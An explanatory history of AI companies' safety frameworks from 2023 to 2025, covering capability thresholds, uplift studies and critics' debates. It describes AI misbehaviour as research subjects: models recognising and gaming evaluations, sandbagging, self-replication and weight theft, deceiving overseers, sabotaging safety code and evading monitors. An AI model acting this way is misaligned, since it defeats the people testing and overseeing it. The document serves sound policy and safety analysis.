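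The two more reliable methods both involve training the model to do the dangerous task, so they can show whether it could do the task but not whether it would have done so without that training. For alignment, Hubinger hoped that researchers would learn to understand a model well enough to know why it behaves as it does. Nobody knew how to measure such understanding, and he called this a critical open problem.

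He thought the world could wait a little for an answer, because most models in 2023 could not cause a catastrophe even if they tried. A company could demonstrate that a model was safe by showing that it lacked the ability to cause one. Once a model had that ability, the company would need a reliable test of alignment or would have to stop. Barnes gave much the same reason for putting capabilities first, and added that existing alignment methods were too weak to do much to keep models safe.

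This argument gives a company no reason to test for weapons rather than autonomy, since both are abilities. But Hubinger's examples suggest why weapons might be easier to test for. Experts can write the answers to biology questions in advance, so those questions fit his most reliable method, while running servers and training models fits the less reliable one. On the other hand, a model that has rented a server and copied itself there has done what the testers were worried about, whereas answering questions about pathogens is still a long way from making one.

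The argument also depends on the tests being done well. ARC Evals hadn't been able to train GPT-4 on its tasks, so its result was closer to the kind Hubinger considered least reliable. His concern about models that recognise tests has since become a practical problem. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that signs of such recognition had risen from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed this awareness, so some of the earlier good behaviour had apparently depended on the model knowing it was being tested.

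### Governments turn to weapons

On 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, testified to a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee that AI might help people make biological weapons. He said that making such a weapon requires some knowledge that people can't find with a search engine or in a textbook, and that AI systems could already supply parts of it, though unreliably. If progress continued, he said, they might supply all the missing parts within two or three years, and many more people could then carry out a large attack.

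Amodei sorted the risks of AI by how soon they might arrive. He focused on biology because he considered the danger near and severe, and placed the threat from autonomous systems further in the future. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified at the same Senate hearing about their worries over losing control of AI.

Four days earlier, the White House had announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies to test their models for several risks, including biological and cyber risks, and for the ability to copy themselves. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) equates this last ability with the one ARC Evals had been studying. A government document now listed an idea from the classic argument alongside weapons.

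President Biden's executive order on AI followed on 30 October. It required developers of certain powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and gave three examples of abilities that would make a model a serious security risk: helping non-experts make or use CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Two days later, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They named deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control as sources of risk, and said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

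These initiatives covered misaligned AI but gave more prominence to weapons and hacking. A company that wanted to show governments it was acting responsibly had a good reason to begin with weapons, but it could not have claimed that governments had asked only about them.

### The ARC Evals proposal

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September, a week before ARC Evals publicly set out the general idea, but it credited ARC Evals with originating the framework. It also said that ARC Evals' advice had been instrumental, especially on tests of autonomy.

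METR proposed that each company's policy cover five things: limits on capability, the protections needed, tests that would give early warning, the response if a model passed a limit, and a way for outsiders to check that the company followed its policy.

The proposal gives two abilities as examples. If a model could help people make biological weapons, the developer would have to prevent outside users and its own staff from getting that help, and stop anyone from stealing the weights. If a model could replicate and adapt on its own, the developer would need very good security. In the longer run, the developer might instead rely on assurance that the model was aligned.

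Most of the dangers that the proposal describes for autonomous replication involve malicious people. For instance, a terrorist group or rogue state might release a model as a computer worm, which could spread to millions of machines. The proposal mentions only in passing that a model might steal its own weights. ARC Evals had begun with concerns about AI takeover, but by September 2023 it was describing autonomous replication largely as a tool for attackers. This made the threshold easier to defend to people who thought takeover was far-fetched, and it let a company accept the threshold without accepting much about misalignment.

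One aim of the proposal was to win support both from people who wanted to halt AI development and from people who thought it was too early to worry. It would stop development if tests found serious danger, and the second group expected them to find none. According to the proposal, adequate protection against the most extreme abilities, such as automating AI research in a way that could quickly lead to human extinction, might need major scientific advances, and a policy might commit the company to an indefinite pause.

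As an exception, the proposal let a developer carry on if it thought less careful competitors were creating an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including urging governments to act. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

### The first policy's two triggers

Anthropic modelled its policy on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. AI Safety Level 1 (ASL-1) covered systems that clearly posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. Anthropic placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2 because the model showed early signs of dangerous ability but was too unreliable to increase the risk much. A model could reach the next level, ASL-3, through either its potential for misuse or its capacity for autonomy.

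| | Misuse | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| What puts a model at ASL-3 | Access to it substantially increases the risk that someone deliberately causes a catastrophe | It shows early signs of being able to replicate by itself |
| How Anthropic would judge this | By comparison with existing sources such as search engines and textbooks | By whether it passes at least half of a set of tasks |
| Tests in September 2023 | Still in development, starting with biological weapons | Five sample tasks with instructions and criteria for success |
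| What Anthropic must do | Protect the weights from theft, and release the model only after experts fail to get catastrophic help from it | The same |

The tests for autonomy were much more exact. Anthropic wanted tasks that would take a human expert between two and eight hours. One was to build a worm that would spread to poorly protected computers and keep running after the testers shut down the machine where it started. Another was to set up a fake version of Anthropic's service to steal customers' access keys. The model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, each with a budget of about $1,000. Anthropic chose this threshold because it reasoned that someone could easily improve a model that succeeded a tenth of the time.

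Anthropic's first scaling policy, published in September 2023, described misuse in general terms and set out a plan for developing tests. Anthropic would work with experts to identify who might attempt an attack and how, then which abilities would help them most, and then how to test for those abilities. The policy warned that specialists disagreed at every stage. It therefore does not fit the claim that companies defined misuse precisely and left autonomy vague. It was closer to the reverse, although Anthropic later changed its autonomy trigger.

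The safeguards do fit the critics' account. Even a model that reached ASL-3 through autonomy alone would be tested mainly for whether people could misuse it, with tests covering at least CBRN weapons and cybersecurity. Anthropic would also monitor conversations for misuse and limit some dangerous abilities to vetted users. The only safeguard clearly directed at the model's own behaviour was a promise to watch logs of internal use for "unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions".

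Anthropic thought an ASL-3 model would be unlikely to survive in the outside world or to get past even simple measures to stop it from stealing its own weights. It was more concerned that a person would steal the model and use it as a weapon. It also saw a small chance that a stolen model could spread by itself after someone improved it. If Anthropic was right, safeguards against misuse were a reasonable response even to the autonomy trigger.

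Anthropic's policy required tests each time the effective computing power behind a model increased fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements made after training. To identify models before they became dangerous, Anthropic set the warning level low enough to leave room for a further sixfold increase in that computing power. If a model reached the warning level before the safeguards for the next safety level were ready, the company would pause training.

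The policy also explained that Anthropic had concentrated on the dangers it thought "most likely to arise first", and for which it expected to be able to design reasonable tests. Both parts of this explanation are close to what Amodei had told the Senate and what Hubinger had written about evaluations. The policy did not mention doubts about the classic argument, and it said that autonomous systems could cause a catastrophe even if nobody meant to misuse them, because methods for steering them were imperfect. It set aside harm to which AI contributes indirectly through broader social processes, as Shevlane and colleagues had done.

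### What Anthropic left for later

Anthropic said it was too early to define ASL-4, the level where misalignment would matter most, but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model. Its guess was that a model might reach ASL-4 if AI had become the main source of national security risk in some area, if the model could survive and replicate in the real world until people made a focused effort to stop it, or if its weights would greatly help a malicious AI programme.

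Anthropic guessed that its safeguards would need to include an "affirmative case" that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe on their own initiative. Making that case would require progress in alignment and in understanding how models work. The company also thought a misaligned ASL-4 model might realise it was being tested and hide its abilities, which would undermine the tests on which the policy depended.

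Anthropic had identified the central problem of misalignment and roughly described what a solution would have to show. It had not said what evidence would be enough, who would judge it, or which tests would show when one was needed. The only protection against this gap was the company's promise to pause if it failed to define ASL-4 in time.

### The dispute of autumn 2023

Hubinger, who had helped draft Anthropic's policy, defended this gap in October in *RSPs are pauses done right*. He wanted every company's policy to contain "an explicitly empty hole" where the alignment tests for models capable of takeover should go. Companies would fill it once researchers had learned to understand the models. If researchers failed, development would stop, and companies would have to move money and people from building larger models to understanding the ones they had. He expected governments to turn the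 promises into law in the meantime.

Hubinger also thought it hardly mattered which dangerous abilities companies measured at first, because such abilities tend to rise together. A company could therefore concentrate on those that were "most salient to policymakers" and most clearly showed the risk. This is a direct argument for putting weapons first, and it came from someone who considered deceptive alignment quite likely. But the argument depends on the correlation, as Hubinger acknowledged when he suggested testing for it. A model might learn a lot of biology well before it can run a server, or the other way round.

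In a reply to Hubinger's post on the Alignment Forum, one reader predicted that companies under pressure for results would fill the gap with the appearance of understanding, and that the demand for concrete proposals would favour whatever people could already measure. Another reader, commenting on LessWrong, doubted that models posed a substantial risk until they could do most of the harm autonomously. This reader saw ASL-3 as useful mainly as preparation and was more interested in ASL-4, for which Anthropic had supplied a short list of countermeasures. The reader thought the company should have described its best current plan for ASL-4 and admitted that the plan would not be safe enough.

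Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that the commitments would make Anthropic stop. He discussed them with another researcher in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a dialogue that raised the question of whether it was bad to lump takeover concerns together with misuse. Safeguards against misuse might also help against takeover, since good security protects against both, but they might make a company look prepared when it was not. The dialogue compared Anthropic's policy to an IOU "on the most important questions".

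Simeon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, called the scaling policies "risk management done wrong". He objected that they didn't state how likely a disaster could be before the risk became unacceptable, as companies in established industries do. This objection applied to misuse too, but it was harder to answer for misaligned systems because there was no record of past attacks on which to base an estimate. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the policies companies had published for the Bletchley summit fell well short of what the danger required.

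Christiano and Karnofsky agreed with more of this than their support for the policies might suggest. Christiano thought the risk from rapid AI development was very large and that even very good policies would not remove it. He thought a lasting, worldwide and well-enforced pause would reduce it further, but he did not want to depend on something so difficult to achieve. Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* that development would ideally pause until people knew how to go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, then pause again, perhaps for decades in total. He supported scaling policies as a compromise with people who did not share his view of the danger.

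After criticism from readers, METR revised its proposal on 26 October to make clear that voluntary policies were not a substitute for regulation. Hubinger and his critics still disagreed about whether an incomplete policy would make stronger rules more likely. Hubinger thought early successes would build political support for later ones, while his critics feared that a policy's reassuring name would lead officials to conclude that someone was already dealing with the problem.

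At the start of 2025, a commenter on Hubinger's post wrote that the plan looked less promising than it had before. The commenter thought most companies were unlikely to adopt good policies before very powerful AI arrived, and that lasting regulation in the United States might not come in time either. Anthropic itself had still not set out its requirements for ASL-4. Hubinger replied that government action had always been part of his plan. The commenter agreed, but thought the post's title overstated what voluntary policies could achieve. Hubinger later pointed out that Anthropic had specified ASL-4 thresholds, one for CBRN weapons and one for AI research, and had tested Claude Opus 4 against them before release.

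## December 2023 to 2024: how misuse and autonomy thresholds came to differ

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, required the same safeguards for a model that became dangerous through its autonomy as for one that became dangerous through misuse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed that December, and the first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, published in October 2024, no longer required the same safeguards for both kinds of danger.

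OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and autonomy. Google DeepMind covered biology, cybersecurity, autonomy and the automation of machine-learning research. Anthropic set formal thresholds only for CBRN weapons and automated AI research. Here is one misuse threshold from each company beside one for autonomy:

| | Misuse | Autonomy |
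|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | The model lets an expert develop a new kind of threat, or helps anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a CBRN threat | The model can do new, open-ended machine-learning work on a company's real code that would be a significant step towards improving itself |
| Google DeepMind, level 1 | The model significantly helps a non-expert develop known biological threats, compared with other means | The model acquires resources by itself and uses them to run and sustain copies of itself on rented hardware |
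| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons | The model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speeds up AI progress |

### How exact the thresholds were

None of the three misuse thresholds defines how much help is too much. OpenAI used the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance", while Google DeepMind and Anthropic referred to significant help. In December 2024 Karnofsky complained that company thresholds left a lot of room for interpretation. All three of his examples were misuse thresholds, though the Anthropic example came from the older version of its policy.

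Anthropic's new version came closest to a usable definition. The company would compare what attackers could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, assuming they had funding and up to a year but no specialised expertise at the start. But Anthropic said it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold. It instead kept a confidential list of worrying abilities, which it planned to share with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum.

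The autonomy thresholds were at least as precise as the misuse thresholds. Google DeepMind's threshold depended on whether a model could rent a server and keep a copy of itself running there, which a tester can observe. OpenAI's example of a task at the "High" level was a change to OpenAI's own code that trains a new model to be better at editing code. Its "Critical" level included a model that could find and confirm, without help, a way to make training twice as efficient.

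Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computing power used to train leading models grew about 4.2-fold a year, while better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8 a year and improvements made after training a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these come to about 35-fold a year. A model would cross the threshold if it brought about two years of such progress in one, which is 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. The combined figure is uncertain because the factor for improvements after training was an informal estimate, and Anthropic called measuring the combined quantity an open research question.

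An exact threshold can still be in the wrong place. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was pleased with the beta version overall but thought its "High" level for autonomy was set too high. If so, a model could become dangerous before it triggered any response.

### What crossing a threshold required

On paper, OpenAI's autonomy thresholds were as binding as its weapons thresholds, because the same rules applied to every category. If a model was rated "High" in any of them, the company would tighten security and would not release the model until safeguards had lowered the rating to "Medium". If a model was rated "Critical", OpenAI would develop it further only once safeguards had lowered the rating to "High".

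The safeguards suited misuse better than misalignment. OpenAI's examples included refusals, limiting access to trusted users and removing material from the training data. In a sample scorecard with invented results, a model could buy server space before the safeguards were added but not afterwards. Such safeguards are a sensible way to stop a customer from using the model to spread copies of itself. But this kind of test wouldn't show whether the model might try the same thing unasked, particularly inside the company, where staff may work with versions that lack the safeguards.

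Google DeepMind didn't tie any of its thresholds to particular safeguards. It described five levels of security and four levels of protection for models in use, and said it would draw up a response once a model passed an early-warning test. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would pause release or development, or add other measures such as more precise tests. *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an annotated summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that the company had not published a plan for what it would do when a model passed. DeepMind also treated weapons and autonomy alike, but only because neither had a fixed consequence.

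Misuse and autonomy thresholds clearly differ in version 2.0 of Anthropic's framework. A model that crossed the CBRN threshold needed both of the company's ASL-3 standards, one to prevent theft of the weights and one to prevent misuse of the model. Anthropic listed seven criteria for the misuse standard and published a plan with four layers of protection, including access checks and classifiers that scan conversations as they happen.

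At minimum, the policy required only the security standard for automated AI research. Anthropic expected to add stronger security, and *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) mentions "potentially ASL-4 or higher standards". Anthropic also expected to require a strong affirmative case about the risk that the model was pursuing misaligned goals, which would probably be much harder to produce than a good classifier. Anthropic put off specifying what the case had to contain, so in October 2024 its engineers could start building protections against misuse but had no comparable target for misalignment.

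### From trigger to checkpoint

Version 2.0 also turned the replication trigger in Anthropic's first policy into a "checkpoint", which a model reaches when it can do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint no longer automatically required the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic aimed to have met, or nearly met, the ASL-3 security standard by then. It would then test the model against the full threshold for AI research and work out the missing safeguards in more detail.

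Anthropic said it had chosen the original trigger to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not require ASL-3 safeguards. In a LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critic called the trigger "downgraded" and found it unsettling that the company had not explained its reasoning.

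This complaint is partly fair, because Anthropic gave its conclusion and some history but no evidence that a model with these abilities was less dangerous than it had thought. But in its first policy, it had already described such a model as unlikely to survive in the outside world, so that policy's safeguards may have been stronger than the danger required. The revision removed Anthropic's only threshold that directly concerned replication. The company now mentioned replication as one of several abilities that might deserve similar attention once a model reached the checkpoint.

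The revision also left some kinds of misuse without a threshold. Anthropic set none for cyberattacks and promised only to keep assessing them, partly because the same skills might help defenders. It left out persuasion because it considered the subject too poorly understood. These choices narrowed the policy's thresholds to AI research and the weapons that could kill the most people.

### What the companies wrote about misaligned models

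OpenAI's 27-page beta contains one requirement about alignment. For a model at the "Critical" level, the company would need "dependable evidence" that the model was aligned enough not to start tasks of that severity unless explicitly told to. OpenAI did not describe this evidence or require anything similar at "High". Its sample tests for autonomy included whether a model could cheat to obtain a reward and whether it could break through the defences around its own weights, but these also measured ability, with a success rate as the result.

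OpenAI described the framework as only one part of its approach to safety, alongside alignment research, which partly explains what the framework leaves out. But the framework was supposed to establish when OpenAI should hold back a model, which a research programme doesn't do.

Google DeepMind defined autonomy as a kind of misuse. It explained its replication threshold by the harm a model reaching it could do "if misused", especially with support from well-equipped bad actors. The company mentioned misaligned AI only under future work, where it wrote that it might need new tests and ways of controlling AI systems that act against people. The future work list also included chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, although Google DeepMind was already testing its models for those.

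The company had people who understood the problem. Rohin Shah, who had argued with Krueger about how to classify AI accidents, helped write the framework. Allan Dafoe, who had helped introduce the idea of structural risk in 2019, helped lead the work and presented it publicly with two colleagues in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*.

Anthropic also treated AI systems that try to subvert their operators' goals as a future risk, and expected to refine its policy to address it. By the end of 2024, all three companies had acknowledged misalignment in writing, but none had said what test result would show that a model was too misaligned to release.

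### How researchers measure uplift

To measure uplift, researchers give the same tasks to two groups of people, only one of which has the model. If the group with the model averages 6 out of 10 and the other averages 5, the uplift is one point. The researchers assign people at random because otherwise the more skilled participants might end up in the group with the model.

OpenAI ran a study like this on biological threats and published it in January 2024 as *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. OpenAI knew of no larger study of this kind with human participants. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. In each group, 25 people could use the internet and GPT-4, and the other 25 could use only the internet.

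The experts had a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. Each participant received five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and all but two finished in time. OpenAI used different agents across the tasks so that nobody could combine the answers into a working plan. Specialists then graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

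| Average gain with GPT-4, on a 10-point scale | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

GPT-4 made no clear difference to how original the answers were, how long they took or how difficult people found the tasks.

None of the gains was statistically significant. A result is significant if it would be unlikely to occur by chance when the model makes no real difference. OpenAI made many comparisons, which raised the chance that at least one would look impressive by luck, so it used a standard correction that requires stronger evidence for each. If it had looked only at total accuracy, it would not have needed the correction, and the difference would have been significant.

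OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought this conclusion might overstate the results. He had the same doubt about a study by the research organisation RAND, which tested only whether models helped people plan an attack and concluded that they did not increase the risk of one.

The words "at most" are hard to defend, because the study had so few people in each group that it could detect only very large effects and couldn't rule out a moderate one. OpenAI acknowledged this weakness but said that a bigger study would itself be a hazard, since each participant learns something about creating biological threats. It also argued that the usual statistical standards are a poor fit for safety tests, because they are designed mainly to avoid false alarms, and missing a real danger would be worse.

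Even a larger study would not have settled how much uplift is dangerous. OpenAI tried counting the people who scored at least 8 out of 10, but it had no firm reason for choosing 8. On almost every task, more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it, though again the differences were not statistically significant.

The study also tested only access to information, not the ability to make anything. OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous material people could find online without a model. Because bioterrorism is still rare, OpenAI suggested that the bigger obstacles were probably access to a laboratory and the skill to work in one. If so, even a large gain on written tasks might add little to the real danger.

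### How autonomy tests differ

Testers can measure a model's autonomy without volunteers by giving it a task and recording how often it succeeds. They can then move on to tasks that would take a skilled person longer, as in Anthropic's range of two to eight hours. OpenAI's sample scorecard includes tests with and without volunteers. For CBRN, people using a model compete with people using only a search engine. For autonomy, the model tries to buy server space, complete freelance jobs or do research engineering, and testers record its success rate.

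These tests are easier to repeat than a study that requires background checks and a secure building, but they have their own problems. Within about a year, Anthropic replaced the sample autonomy tasks from its first policy because it thought others gave a stronger assessment. In a compliance review, it also found that some tests had left out standard ways of getting the best performance from a model, so the scores might have understated a model's capabilities.

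Neither kind of test measures what a model is inclined to do, and neither did the replication test on GPT-4. This limit hardly matters if the fear is that a criminal will order a model to spread across the internet, so Google DeepMind's definition of autonomy as misuse fitted the existing tests.

### Why the designers began with weapons

Karnofsky gave the fullest account of the reasons in two papers in 2024. In the first, for the Carnegie Endowment, his main example of an if-then commitment concerned chemical or biological weapons. He suggested figures that the companies had left out. Under his proposal, a model would cross the threshold if it gave more than a 10% chance of success to an attacker with, for example, a college education, $50,000 and six months.

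Part of the appeal is that it is clear what the threat is, namely an amateur with an expert adviser. The damage could also be enormous. COVID-19, for comparison, cost trillions of dollars in lost output. In his second paper, Karnofsky looked for dangers with a real possibility of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion. He left out fraud, for example, because banks would probably improve their defences after the first incidents.

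He thought the case for hacking was weaker than the case for biology. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack did an estimated $10 billion of damage, and defenders could use the same AI tools to find and repair their own weaknesses. Anthropic reasoned similarly about CBRN weapons, where it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to offset the added danger.

Karnofsky also wanted thresholds that could guide the design of tests. He proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. A limit eval for weapons might have a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. Developers could then design easier-to-run tests that any model capable of this would also pass.

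This reason for putting weapons first is weaker than it may seem. Karnofsky's own list included automated AI research, so he evidently thought autonomy could meet the same standard. OpenAI's study had also shown how hard it was to interpret a measurement of uplift. OpenAI gave a more practical reason for starting where it did. Models at the time were best at gathering and combining written information, so it considered easier access to information about known threats the most immediate risk.

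Governments' expertise on these weapons might have been another reason to start there, but none of the three frameworks gives it as a reason. Karnofsky cited President Biden's executive order and the Bletchley Declaration to show that people commonly discussed the danger. Anthropic attributed its priorities to commissioned research, experts, forecasters and discussions with other companies.

Karnofsky explicitly argued, as METR had in its 2023 proposal, that people with different views could agree on this approach. He was discussing disagreement over how soon a dangerous model will arrive, and did not mention AI takeover in this argument. The argument probably also applies to disagreement about takeover, because someone who thinks takeover is fanciful can still support a rule about terrorists.

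Karnofsky had a separate reason for keeping the list of autonomy thresholds short, which was that one ability could serve as a warning of others. He therefore included automated AI research to stand in for autonomous research in many fields. He took automated AI research very seriously because the leading AI teams each had at most a few hundred researchers and engineers, and a model that could replace them might add the equivalent of hundreds of thousands more. He also thought safeguards against misaligned models might not become reliable for a long time, if ever. He acknowledged that nobody had yet published an in-depth analysis of any of the threats on his list.

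At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the companies each committed to publishing a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each company would set thresholds at which severe risks became intolerable, explain how it had decided on them, and take advice from governments where appropriate. If it could not keep a risk below the threshold, it would not develop or release the model.

Companies would still choose their own thresholds. When the UK government announced the commitments, it gave misuse by bad actors as its example of a risk to examine. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, ministers at the same summit had a broader list, which included help with chemical or biological weapons and an AI system's ability to evade human oversight through deception or autonomous replication. A company that wrote only about weapons would have left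 out a danger that governments had already named.

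## 2025: OpenAI's five criteria, the first triggered safeguards and the complaint about misalignment

At the Seoul summit, the companies had promised to explain how they set their thresholds. OpenAI explained its reasoning in the second version of its Preparedness Framework, published on 15 April 2025, shortly before it released its o3 model. Under this version, OpenAI would closely track an ability only if the danger it created met five criteria.

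### Five tests for a danger

A danger had to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI said that Meta's framework had partly informed this list. It did not publish its working for each danger, but applying the tests to biological weapons and to a model that hides its abilities gives roughly these results:

| Test | What OpenAI requires | Help with biological weapons | A model that hides its abilities |
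|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from advanced AI to severe harm | An amateur gets expert advice and makes a known pathogen | The company underrates the model and releases it without enough safeguards |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Experts can write questions about each stage of the work | The model can fail the tests on purpose |
| Severe | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | An epidemic could do this | It depends on which ability the model hides |
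| Net new | An outcome that the tools of 2021 could not produce at that scale or cost, or for that kind of attacker | Few amateurs could have done it before | Earlier tools did not do this |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to prevent it once it has begun | Nobody can recall a contagious agent | It depends, again, on the hidden ability |

Biological weapons meet all five criteria, though they count as "measurable" only on a generous reading, because OpenAI had found its own uplift study hard to interpret in 2024. The company now tested models on five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to its release. It also checked whether the models could use relevant tools, for example to order materials online.

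A low score on such tests doesn't show that a model can't do the task, because it may have failed on purpose. OpenAI calls this "sandbagging". It planned either to find ways of testing that overcome it or to assume a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do.

Four of the five tests depend on the danger itself, but "measurable" depends on how far research has got. A danger as severe as any other could therefore stay off the main list because nobody had found a good way to measure it. The "measurable" test doesn't always favour misuse. OpenAI's first framework covered nuclear and radiological weapons, but the second took them off the main list, partly because nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons without classified information.

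### What OpenAI tracked, studied and dropped

Three "tracked categories" passed the tests: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI would measure these abilities whenever it released a model that the framework covered. Five others became "research categories", for which it promised to develop better tests and a clearer account of the threat. It gave only a potential response for each:

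| Research category | What OpenAI might do |
|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy: carrying out a long series of harmful actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is also "High" or "Critical" in a tracked category |
| Sandbagging | Overcome it in testing, or assume a cautious upper estimate |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Turn it into a tracked category |
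| Undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving overseers or planting flaws in safety code | Require safeguards that hold up against this behaviour |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

Most of the dangers that distinguish a misaligned model from a misused one are on this second list. OpenAI had begun to include what a model tends to do, as well as what it can do, in its definitions of sandbagging and undermining safeguards. But it had not set a "High" or "Critical" threshold for either.

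OpenAI's first framework had a single category for model autonomy, which the second version split into three. Self-improvement stayed on the main list because OpenAI considered a rapid and hard-to-track acceleration of AI progress a plausible, new and possibly irreversible danger. Long-range autonomy and replication became research categories because OpenAI thought its accounts of those threats were not yet mature enough.

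OpenAI left persuasion, which had also been a category in the first framework, off the research list. It said that many of the problems persuasion raises need society-wide solutions, and that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. It planned to address the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

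In their *Fortune* report *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) found experts divided about this. Oren Etzioni, the founder of an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, thought it a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. An anonymous AI safety researcher found OpenAI's approach reasonable, since persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and vaguer than helping with a weapon or a cyberattack. OpenAI left sandbagging on the research list for much the same reason, which here applies to a form of misuse.

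### Where the protections against a misaligned model applied

For each tracked category, the framework listed the safeguards that a model would need at the "High" level:

| Category | Security for the weights | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Yes | Before external release | Not listed |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | Before external release | Before large-scale use inside OpenAI |
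| AI self-improvement | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

OpenAI treated cybersecurity differently because a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might get past the company's own sandboxes and monitors. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and reduce every other risk.

In an appendix, OpenAI states that "several" of the tracked abilities create risks from misaligned models, though the table requires protection against misalignment for only one, cybersecurity. OpenAI lists extending that requirement to the other two only as a potential response to long-range autonomy. Its general instructions for choosing safeguards cover both malicious users and misaligned models, so its Safety Advisory Group could have asked for protection against misalignment in any category.

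OpenAI gave little explanation for the gap under self-improvement. It described "High" as a milestone by which it would need significant progress on safety research, operations and security to be ready for "Critical". It would halt further development at "Critical" in any category until it had specified adequate safeguards. It said its approach at that level would have to withstand both malicious people and misaligned models.

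The appendix also describes what could count as protection against a misaligned model. OpenAI could argue that:

- the model can't carry out the harmful task by itself
- it reliably applies human values in new situations
- it reliably follows instructions, and those instructions rule out the harm
- people and other AI systems would detect and stop a harmful action
- its permissions and surroundings leave it no means of doing the harm

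OpenAI needed to establish one or more of these for each plausible route to severe harm. Some of the evidence it proposed was specific. For instance, staff could test a monitor by training a model to misbehave, or by acting as a misbehaving model themselves, and measuring how often the monitor caught the misbehaviour. This went much further than the first framework, which had a single requirement about alignment.

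### The critics' case and OpenAI's reasons

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the safety practices of AI companies, wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the new text was more sensibly organised and much better on misalignment. He welcomed its attention to models that OpenAI uses internally, before or without releasing them. He also thought it corrected a confused approach to misuse. Under the old plan, OpenAI would add safeguards, then repeat its dangerous-capability tests to see whether the score fell. But a model that refuses a direct request may still comply with a cleverly worded one, and OpenAI itself now called the old method flawed.

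Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be. Safeguards had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard that could justify almost any decision. He was especially worried about the evidence OpenAI might accept for alignment. It proposed to look for bad behaviour in tests and in the records of earlier models, but a scheming model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none would turn up in testing. Hubinger had made a similar objection in 2023, and it applies to the second and third arguments in OpenAI's list. The last two depend less on the model's good intentions, and Stein-Perlman thought they could work, though he expected OpenAI to test them badly.

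Stein-Perlman tentatively wanted self-improvement, like cybersecurity, to trigger protection against misalignment when OpenAI used a model internally. He thought misuse for biology or hacking was relatively low-stakes when a company runs the model on its own servers, because people would probably notice small attacks before large ones and the company could withdraw the model. This argument is more convincing for hacking than for biology, where the first successful attack might cause an epidemic.

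In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the second framework a step backwards "on net", though he had been pleased with the first overall. He objected to the five tests because they limit the framework to dangers that somebody has already named and learned to measure. A system more capable than its overseers may find a way to cause harm that none of them thought of. He thought that if OpenAI needed more research to measure a danger, it should make a qualitative judgement in the meantime and treat a suspected "High" as a "High".

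OpenAI's first framework had a category for unforeseen dangers, called "unknown unknowns", which the second removed. Mowshowitz thought such a category was necessary because it could cover dangers nobody had yet identified. Stein-Perlman thought it had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it. Stein-Perlman was also content to see persuasion removed, but Mowshowitz argued that a sufficiently persuasive AI could do harm that is irreversible in practice, because it could persuade people not to stop it.

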